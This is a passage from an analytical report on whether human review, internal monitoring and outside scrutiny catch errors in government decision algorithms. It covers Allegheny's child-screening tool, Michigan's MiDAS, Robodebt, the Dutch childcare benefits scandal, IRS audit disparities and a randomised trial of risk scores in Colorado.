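### Can a rule count on human review?

Many rules on government AI rely on officials to catch errors. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they require officials to judge when to override an algorithm, which research suggests people cannot do reliably. He also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed tools seem legitimate and lets agencies and suppliers blame the tools' errors on the officials who use them.

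The Allegheny case partly addresses the first of these points. An automatic system would have acted on every wrong score, but staff corrected many of them. They also limited a racial disparity. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the county would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others if it had followed the displayed scores alone. Staff actually investigated 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the county adopted the tool.

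Green's point about legitimacy still holds. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reports that the county has answered concerns about the tool by saying that hotline workers decide what happens and can always override it. Both statements are true, but they don't show how well workers use their power to override the tool. The public learned that only because a fault happened to create a natural experiment and the county was unusually willing to share the data. Most agencies that give the same assurance have no such evidence to support it.

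Green would keep officials involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before it adopts a tool, and then to submit the evidence for public review. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically test this by showing workers false scores on live reports of child abuse. An agency could instead plant wrong scores in closed cases and ask staff to decide them again, though people may behave differently when no child is at risk. Even an imperfect test would be better than the usual practice of just writing that "a human makes the final decision."

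### What experiments add

Experiments can control which errors people see, and their results depend heavily on the kind of error. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias in that sense. This doesn't show that people resist bad advice, because they could accept it equally readily from either source.

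In the second experiment, the 904 participants accepted advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, a tendency called selective adherence. As before, this was true for algorithms and experts alike. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this tendency. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but if they are right, the result may not last.

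The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants were not civil servants, but public bodies do similar work when they recruit staff or assess applications.

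The difference from Allegheny is that the error there was visible in a single case. A hotline worker could open a family's file and see three earlier reports that the score had missed. A recruiter who sees the system rank one man above one woman can't tell whether it is biased, because there may be good reasons for that choice. Bias shows up only when many decisions are compared. Even a careful official therefore usually can't catch discrimination case by case, and the agency has to look for it in its pooled data.

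Officials can also bring their own bias to an override. Cheng and Chouldechova describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations to release without cash bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. But in Allegheny, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on the child's race.

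Experienced professionals don't always catch visible errors, and the kind they catch can differ from one setting to another. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study from Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. When the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff caught the mistakenly low scores.

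Recent field research still doesn't show how often officials catch a system's errors. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's tool that applies written benefit rules and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. The city's public register describes the caseworkers' discretion. In workshops, eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices identified hazards that the register did not reveal, such as wrongly denied benefits and a gradual loss of performance. The study was designed to map what could go wrong, so it doesn't measure how often caseworkers catch an error.

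Caseworkers can check a rule engine against the law, but they have no such text to check a risk score against. Results from one kind of tool may therefore not apply to the other. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) found that 41% of the papers it reviewed drew broader conclusions than the systems in them could support.

### What a reviewer needs

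Allegheny's workers had information that did not come through the tool, which is what matters most for catching its errors. They had spoken to the person making the report and could open the underlying records themselves. A benefits official who sees only a fraud score and the database entries behind it is much less able to catch an error, because a wrong entry will make both the score and the official's review wrong in the same way.

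Access to the records helps officials catch errors only if they keep using it. More than 60% of surveyed screeners rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already searched, so they had no need to. Others reasoned that the score was based on the same data, but that reasoning fails when the system retrieves the data incorrectly, which is when a further search matters.

Agencies could display the inputs beside the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this might have helped workers spot the false zeros, but they also see a risk that workers would have trusted the summary and stopped opening the files. Agencies could also make officials record a first judgement before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed, but a recorded first judgement would at least let the agency compare the final decision with one that the tool had not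 influenced.

Reviewers also need time to catch errors. A typical report takes Allegheny's staff 30 to 60 minutes. In late 2017, as calls rose and colleagues left or went on medical leave, staff began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded, before running the score or completing the usual review. A week or two later, some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. No monitoring covered this step, and the managers did not report it. The county admits it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". An agency that cuts staff because a tool saves time may lose the review that made the tool acceptable.

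Officials' authority to override a system depends partly on how much effort an override takes. In the second version of Allegheny's tool, the highest-risk reports are investigated by default, and Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a supervisor who disagrees must justify the decision in writing. The written reasons are useful to anyone who later checks the tool. But agreeing requires no writing, so on a busy evening the requirement pushes staff towards accepting the score.

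In April 2019 the county was disappointed that staff followed the high-risk default only about 61% of the time, and it was considering ways to press them to agree more often with very high and very low scores. It had a serious argument, because many of the children whose reports staff closed were teenagers with long histories, and hospital data showed that high-scoring children were more likely to be injured. But staff had just worked with faulty scores for more than two years, and their willingness to disagree had limited the damage.

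Experience may not help workers much in catching a tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues worried that only workers trained before the tool arrived would know how to judge a case without it. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that those workers compensated for wrong scores better than newer colleagues did, though with 11 senior screeners and 16 regular newer ones, they could have missed a modest difference. They also found that newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely, so agreement with a tool may increase because older staff retire.

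People can't improve their judgement if they never learn how their decisions turned out. In Allegheny, useful feedback is possible because the social workers who visit families do not know the score. If they did, a high score might persuade them to open a case, and the case would then seem to confirm the tool's prediction. Feedback on closed reports is harder to get because, although a second report about the same child is a warning sign, a child may be unsafe even if nobody reports them again.

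### Overrides as a warning signal

Each override is a small piece of evidence about the tool, and it arrives the same day, while a two-year prediction takes two years to check. The county already collected the figures. Its table for December 2016 to November 2018, when the scoring fault was present, shows what staff did at each level of score:

| Displayed score | Screened in | Accepted for services, of those screened in |
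|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| No score | 23% | 29% |

Staff investigated nearly a third of the low-scoring reports, and social workers accepted 35% of those families for services, not far below the 45% in the mandatory group. An analyst who saw this should have asked why the rates were so close. This was partly because staff picked out the most worrying low-scoring reports, and those families would need services more often even if the tool worked perfectly. But false zeros would produce the same pattern. An analyst could have checked for them with little effort by reading fifty of the low-scoring files that led to services and comparing each record with the inputs the model had used.

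The total rate of disagreement is much less informative. The county said that staff dismissed 30% of the highest-risk cases, which Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, took as a sign of an unacceptably high error rate. The county took similar figures as a reason to seek more agreement between staff and the tool. Neither conclusion follows from the number alone, since an override can mean that the tool was wrong, that the official was wrong, or that no investigator was free.

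A change in the override rate is more useful than the rate itself. Suppose a hotline marks 240 reports a month as high-risk and staff normally override 39% of those ratings. Chance alone will often move the monthly rate by up to six percentage points, so a rise to 45% would be hard to distinguish from chance after one month but clear if it lasted for three. The agency would then have to rule out other causes, such as new staff or a shortage of investigators, before attributing the rise to the model.

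For officials' disagreements to reveal a tool's errors, monitoring has to record who decided, what the tool displayed and why the official disagreed. The reason matters most, because "Score ignores two earlier reports" helps an engineer find a broken query and "disagree with score" does not. Allegheny gave its workers a way to flag scores that seemed wrong or surprising. This is presumably the "Enhanced WTF button" that Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice* lists among the improvements in version two.

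A log of overrides helps catch errors only while officials still disagree with the score for good reasons. If staff come to accept nearly every score, the override rate will be low and steady, as it would be with an excellent tool. Having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score would help distinguish habitual acceptance from an accurate tool.

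## Who finds the failures that internal checks miss?

When neither its measurements nor its staff lead an agency to correct a fault, outsiders usually have to force it to. In the best-documented cases, the outsiders were claimants, judges, lawyers, reporters or researchers. But the agency had often been warned, sometimes years before, and carried on.

### Two collections of cancelled systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues asked experts and searched press reports and official documents for automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Governments cancelled 31 of these after putting them into use, ended nine after a pilot, dropped three during development, and banned or suspended 18 in advance. Many of those 18 were police uses of facial recognition.

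Of the 31 system cancellations that came after implementation, 17 involved critical or investigative media coverage and 18 involved a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both.

Concern inside government about whether the system worked also contributed to 31 of all 61 decisions, more than any other factor. This is a different group from the earlier 31, because it includes pilots and systems that had not been launched. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26 decisions, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19.

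Most systems had more than one of these factors, and the counts don't show who noticed the problem first. A newspaper story may lead an agency to doubt its system. An agency may also look for problems itself, as the German state of Baden-Württemberg did when it invited an independent review of a predictive policing system it was testing. The review informed the state's decision to drop the system.

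*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) presents timelines of 40 campaigns against public and private systems. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. A typical campaign starts with discovery, when somebody reveals that a system exists or does harm. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence by testing the system or requesting documents. They then publicize their findings and argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or change nothing. The last phase, called "death", is winding the system down. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

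Failures can take a long time to discover when people don't know that a system is judging them. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations used on other people. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, as reporters did with New York City's chatbot for businesses, but a benefit claimant can't run a fraud model on her own file.

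Critics can sometimes estimate an algorithm's effects themselves. Missouri published its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers then had nurses fill in the new assessment for 1,200 patients to estimate how the algorithm would affect people's care.

The time between a failure's exposure and a decision about the system varied widely. Oregon decided to halt a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Ending a system through the courts took far longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

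### What the collections leave out

Both collections depend on public information, and Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because there was enough of it to build a timeline. The collections may therefore miss faults that agencies find and fix quickly, and they can't include faults that nobody noticed.

Suppose a country's public systems have 200 serious faults. Agencies might quietly fix 150, while outsiders expose 20 and nobody finds the other 30. Or agencies might fix only 10, while outsiders still expose 20 and nobody finds the other 170. A researcher who collected the public cases would get the same 20 either way, all exposed by outsiders. Such collections are good evidence of how outsiders find faults, but researchers can't use them to estimate what share of faults outsiders find or to judge whether internal checks usually work.

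Researchers who rely on public records can also give critics too much credit. Johnson and colleagues describe Epic's new sepsis model as a repair made after independent investigations, although Epic had started work on it before the critical Michigan study came out. Few owners explained why they abandoned a system, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may have had reasons that never became public.

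Unlike the counts, individual cases can show what the agency knew before the public did. Lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed this unusually clearly for a few systems, starting with one in Michigan.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace a 30-year-old computer system. The agency also laid off about a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, according to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026).

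MiDAS used fixed rules, not machine learning. The rules were arranged as "logic trees", according to FindLaw's text of the 2023 appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in a claimant's records, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or no reply, led to a finding of fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

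One MiDAS rule spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, truthfully reporting no earnings. MiDAS divides $6,500 by 13 and assigns $500 to each week, which creates seven false discrepancies with her reports.

Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after MiDAS launched, and that the agency's income from fraud cases went from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. A control chart would have flagged a change of that size almost at once. But the agency had bought MiDAS partly to find fraud that the old system missed, so it took the rise as proof of success rather than a sign of trouble.

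Judges who heard claimants' appeals soon had better evidence. On 29 April 2014, less than seven months after the launch, one judge threw out a finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The worker had accurately reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. The Detroit Free Press found this and similar decisions through a records request, and Government Technology carries its report as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In July 2014, a second judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information claimants had supplied. In January 2015, a third explained that a claimant's faxed form never reached MiDAS because the system could not read scanned documents.

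The agency's contractor mostly praised MiDAS in its reports but also described trouble with data from the old system in May and September 2014. Gilman cites reporting that agency managers responded to critical judges by complaining to a senior hearing-system official, who then pressured the judges.

Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says it is unclear when he gave this advice and to which of two directors. Sharon Moffet-Massey, director from April 2014, said she had not known of any real problems, although she received updates on the project at least every two weeks.

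The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Accounts differ on why. According to the court, Moffet-Massey ordered the change because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Gilman credits pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit, the press and the public. Both explanations are plausible. *Criminalizing the unemployed*, an article in the local paper Metro Times, had covered the lawsuit in July, so the agency was already under outside pressure when staff raised their concerns.

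The official reviews came too late to explain the decision by themselves. The US Department of Labor began examining the agency's practices in 2015, but it did not issue a written warning until September or a formal finding until November. Between the two, Moffet-Massey was still arguing that federal rules allowed automatic findings. The state's auditor did not report until February 2016.

### Counting Michigan's errors

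Outsiders also helped produce the first real measurement of MiDAS's errors. In 2016, US Representative Sander Levin pressed the governor to have the fraud cases reviewed. FOX 17 (2016), a Michigan television station, reported that December that the agency had rechecked 22,427 of them and announced that it had overturned 93%. Levin then called for a review of every case, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). An appeals court later credited the 93% figure to the state auditor, but it came from the agency's own review.

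The final results appeared in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% error rate is a better figure for MiDAS than the well-known 93%, which covers only the first batch. Almost half the findings in the second row were wrong, even though an investigator was involved. The agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases, so the lower rate doesn't prove that they caught half the errors.

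A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have been overpaid. The agency, which had an interest in this account, said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Overpayment without intent to cheat is not fraud, but MiDAS treated it as fraud. In other cases the supposed earnings did not exist. The agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of reversals to averaging quarterly wages, a practice that the Department of Labor had since disallowed.

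Claimants and the agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, but the 62,784 in the review had never gone to appeal, so judges saw only about 7% of the total. Claimants alleged in court that MiDAS posted questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, and that most people learned of a finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. However, the appeals court found in 2023 that the four claimants still in one lawsuit had received notices before they lost any money.

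The agency could have discovered the scale of the problem without waiting for anyone to appeal. If it had asked an investigator to reread 50 randomly chosen computer-only findings in early 2014, it would have overturned about 42, assuming the later reversal rate applied. At that error rate, even ten files would have been enough to cause alarm.

The review eventually covered 49,910 people. The agency reversed 43,928 findings, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. Some of the people accused lost wages and tax refunds, went bankrupt or lost their homes. About 3,000 of them later shared in a $20 million settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

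### Robodebt

Australia's government made much the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had declared. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it spread a person's income evenly over the year. Like MiDAS, it used fixed rules, and it left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the launch, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts from averaged income did not appear consistent with the law. The government went ahead with a limited version in 2015. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal, and news outlets were reporting the distress it caused.

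By early 2017 the problem was public, and part of the government had known about the legal risk for more than two years, but Robodebt continued until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that during that time oversight bodies held several inquiries and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many cases. The tribunal made these decisions at its first level, where decisions aren't published. The government complied with each decision and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income.

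The government also insisted that the system was working as intended, and Charette reports that it refused a parliamentary group's call to halt the system. The government was right in a narrow sense, because the software did the calculation its designers had asked for. Monitoring that compared the outputs with the specification would therefore have found nothing wrong. The scheme needed a comparison with people's actual fortnightly earnings, or with the law.

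Recipients and their lawyers finally stopped the scheme through the Federal Court. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024). The scheme had raised such debts against more than 400,000 people.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined why nobody had ended Robodebt sooner. Its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. The Australian Government accepted in its response that existing checks and balances should have stopped Robodebt long before the court ruling.

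### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In MiDAS and Robodebt, each victim could see the error. The woman in the example knew she had earned nothing in those seven weeks. Dutch parents whom the tax authority accused of childcare benefit fraud also knew they had not cheated, but they could not know why it had picked them.

The tax authority adopted an automated system in 2013 to look for fraud in these benefits. Its risk model did use machine learning. According to Gilman, the model associated fraud with low income and ethnic minorities, and its data included whether a parent had a second nationality. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents, who had to repay benefits and pay fines, often amounting to thousands of euros. Gilman also reports that there were suicides and that more than 1,600 children went into foster care.

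The model was only part of the problem. It helped select which parents officials would examine, but officials then demanded full repayment over small paperwork errors. Parents could not find out which document was missing or what they were accused of, and challenges took a very long time. With a more accurate model, officials would have examined fewer of these parents but treated the rest just as harshly.

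By March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had warned in an internal memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo did not become public until 2020. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed the affair in 2018, with help from members of parliament who kept asking questions. Gilman writes that officials hid how the system worked and misled parliament. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

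Measuring the discrimination took longer than exposing the false accusations. Gilman cites a finding that the system was 3.52 times as likely to pick out people of foreign descent. The figure comes from an account of an investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, published in 2022, nine years after the system launched. A parent could tell a reporter about a false accusation, but calculating that ratio required data on thousands of parents.

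In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. A privacy challenge doesn't require proving how many of a system's outputs are wrong, which is useful when the government won't release them.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so it could not look up whether it audited one racial group more than another. In January 2023, Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues, a team of academics and Treasury staff with access to tax records, published an estimate that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used names and neighbourhoods to infer the probability that a taxpayer was Black. In May, the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion.

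Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the public doesn't know how much they rely on fixed rules and how much on statistical models. The researchers built their own selection models to look for possible causes. A model built to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax did not select Black claimants for audit more often. The disparity tended to appear when the model was built to find wrongly claimed credits instead, or to minimise the share of audits that found nothing.

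That second goal is the same as maximising precision, so an agency that monitored only precision could have widened the racial gap by adjusting its system to improve precision.

In this case there were only hints of a problem. For example, a 2019 map by the news organisation ProPublica showed that many of the most heavily audited counties were poor, rural and largely Black. But a map of counties can't show whether the IRS treats Black and white taxpayers differently within the same county. Testing for that required individual tax records, which the IRS already had, and a method for estimating race.

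### Where the time went

| Case | Launch | Earliest dated warning | Public exposure | Stopped or officially accepted | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2014 | By July 2015 | August 2015 | Claimants, judges, lawyers, reporters |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 | Recipients, their lawyers, tribunal members |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | March 2017 | 2018 | December 2020 | Parents, reporters, members of parliament |
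| US tax audits | Unknown; the study used 2014 tax returns | None known inside the IRS | January 2023 | May 2023 | Researchers with tax records |

Michigan's agency kept making automatic findings for 15 months after the first judge blamed MiDAS. The Dutch government took almost four years to get from Palmen's memo to the inquiry's report, and the Australian government took about five years to get from its lawyers' advice to the end of averaging. The delays may have been longer if there were earlier warnings that no court or inquiry uncovered. A better drift detector would have made little difference in all three cases, because somebody had already identified the fault and the people who could stop the system did not act.

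Publicity did not reliably lead to faster correction either. MiDAS's automatic findings ended within weeks of the July 2015 article, but Robodebt continued through almost three years of bad press. Both governments were collecting money from the people they accused. Michigan's penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM. An office that measures success by money recovered has a strong reason to see a jump in fraud findings as good news and each successful appeal as an exception.

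These cases became famous because they went so badly, so we can't infer the usual delay from them. They also don't show that agencies ignore most warnings, because an agency that investigated its first complaint and switched the system off would never have needed a royal commission.

The faults outsiders can find seem to depend on the information they have. People who know their own earnings can recognise a false debt, and if enough of them can reach a lawyer or a reporter, a pattern will emerge. Finding a disparity between groups requires records on many people, which usually only the government can provide. In Jordan, officials refused to release even the list of indicators that an algorithm uses to decide which poor families receive cash. Johnson and colleagues found that the system was still in use.

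## How can an agency tell whether a system achieves its purpose?

Michigan's agency took a jump in fraud findings as proof that MiDAS was working. Accurate figures on the system's outputs would have exposed that mistake, but they could not have shown whether the state was better off with MiDAS than without it, which requires an impact evaluation. When a system gives families risk scores, for example, an evaluator cannot observe the same family both with and without a score, so the evaluator has to use other families for comparison.

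### When a working programme looks like a failing tool

Suppose a child-protection tool flags 1,000 children, of whom 300 would come to harm if nobody helped. The agency helps all 1,000 and prevents harm to half of the 300. A year later, its records show that 150 of the children were harmed, so the tool's precision appears to be 15% instead of 30%. A control chart would raise an alarm at this drop, even though the tool has not changed and the programme has protected 150 children.

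In general,

$$\text{observed precision} = h\,(1-e)$$

where $h$ is the share of flagged children who would come to harm without help and $e$ is the share of that harm that the help prevents. The agency observes only the result, and very different situations can produce the same one:

| Situation | Harmed without help | Harmed after help | Observed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works, help prevents half the harm | 300 | 150 | 15% |
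| Tool works, help does nothing | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Tool has got worse, help does nothing | 150 | 150 | 15% |

An agency that judged its programme by precision would prefer the second row, in which it helps nobody. Retraining can make matters worse. A new model trained on the 15% figure would rate children like these as fairly safe and might stop flagging them, although they are safe only because they got help.

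This problem is most serious for tools that predict something the agency then tries to prevent, such as child abuse, school dropout or suicide. It affects fraud tools less, because an investigation usually uncovers an overpayment that has already been made.

### Ways to build a comparison

The agency can get the clearest comparison by choosing at random which flagged children to help. If it helps 500 of 1,000, it should later find about 75 harmed children in that group and 150 in the other. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the agency can attribute the difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 20) to the help. Smaller effects require much larger trials. If help prevented only a tenth of the harm, the agency would need about 2,800 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

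No agency could defend leaving 500 endangered children without help for the sake of a study. Choosing who gets help by lottery is easier to justify if there are too few staff to help everyone. The agency can also randomise the score instead of the help, so that officials see the score for some families and decide about the rest as they always have. To decide whether to keep the tool, the agency needs to know whether it leads officials to send help to the right families. Randomising the score measures this, while randomising the help measures whether the help works.

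An agency can also introduce the system office by office and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. This works best if the order is random. Agencies often start where the problem is worst, and an office that has just had its worst year will probably improve somewhat even without the system. The comparison ends when the last office gets the system, so it can miss slow effects.

After launch, an agency can withhold the system's score from officials in a small random share of cases, say one in ten. It can then compare these cases with the rest for as long as the system runs. But with so few cases, the comparison takes a long time to give a clear result, and withholding scores gets harder to defend as evidence grows that the system protects people. The agency should therefore decide in advance what result would make it stop withholding them.

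A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design because it needs only old records, but it is also the weakest. The agency can easily mistake the effects of a new law, a pandemic or a change of staff for the system's effect. It helps to compare the change with that in a similar place without the system. If harm falls from 30% to 20% in the county with the tool and from 30% to 24% in its neighbour, the estimated effect is four percentage points rather than ten. This estimate assumes that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The agency can also compare people on either side of a fixed cutoff, as the Wisconsin school study did, but it learns only about people near the cutoff.

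### A lottery for risk scores

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and chose which families to investigate, about 30% of the total. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in households picked at random, but saw no score for the other households.

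The model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The model used past records but not the new allegation, and workers could already look up nearly all the information it used. They didn't have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions in which it was available.

A household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again. A trial of a similar tool elsewhere had instead assigned whole teams by the day, so a family with several reports could end up in both groups. This problem and disruption from the pandemic left that trial too weak to detect effects on children. Studies of Allegheny's tool had used methods close to a before-and-after comparison. They found smaller racial disparities, but the results for children's welfare were less clear.

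Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records because the score could have influenced the agency's own records. They started counting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial to avoid including medical care that the agency's visit had prompted.

Children whose teams could see scores later had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 43% fall to about a 2% rise.

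The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The fall is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children removed to foster care during the trial and those who were not. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. All six fell, though none significantly at the 5% level, and using a simple count of separate visits gives a p-value of 0.10.

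The largest effect was on the worst cases. About 1.5% of children without scores had extremely high harm, compared with 0.6% of those with scores, a difference of roughly 20 children. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not planned the analysis in advance.

Two checks make a real benefit more likely. Overall hospital use did not change significantly, so families were probably not just avoiding doctors. And when a technical problem hid the score from teams that should have seen it, the children did no better than those in the comparison group. The evidence leans towards a benefit, but the 21% is a rough estimate from one county. It needs a second trial, preferably a more independent one, because Grimon and Mills relied on the tool's developers for the scores and the random assignment.

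### What workers did with the scores

The county did not investigate more families when scores were available, and workers did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. A child's score had almost no relation to the team's decision, whether or not scores were available. Anyone who monitored how often staff followed the tool would have concluded that it made no difference.

Teams that saw scores chose different families to investigate at each score level. Among children whom teams did not investigate, those whose teams had seen a score came to less harm afterwards. No investigator visited either group, so the most likely explanation is that teams with scores were better at recognising which children were safe. When teams with scores did send investigators, they found existing injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% without scores.

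When teams had a score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation in their notes. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the benefits arose because the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder.

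An agency has good reasons not to follow a high score automatically. About 30% of children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The law also requires an investigation for some allegations and doesn't permit one for others, whatever the score.

For the same reason, the county could not test a group in which the model alone decided. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children did no better than when workers who could see the scores made the decisions. Although this is a simulation, it is some evidence against pressing staff to agree with a tool more often, which Allegheny's managers had considered.

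### Effects on different groups

The trial provides weaker evidence on equity. When teams did not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams saw the scores. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Across all risk levels, the scores reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, with wide uncertainty.

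In the group without scores, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more hospital-recorded harm than other children. The estimates suggest that the tool reduced these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a statistical command and corrected the error. An agency that adopted the tool because of an early draft would have relied on the faulty result.

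The simulation also suggests that following the scores alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than workers carried out on their own. An agency that wants to know whether a tool is fair has to evaluate the decisions officials make with it, because these can differ a lot from the model's ranking.

### Gunshot alerts and the meaning of "confirmed"

Evaluating gunshot detection is harder because police often can't establish whether anyone fired a gun. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones and software to identify possible gunshots. A SoundThinking employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

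The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. It counted an alert as producing evidence of gun crime if police recorded an offence likely to involve a gun, such as reckless discharge of a firearm. The report found 4,556 such alerts, or 9.1% of the total. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the inspector general's complaint that police "record-keeping practices are obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

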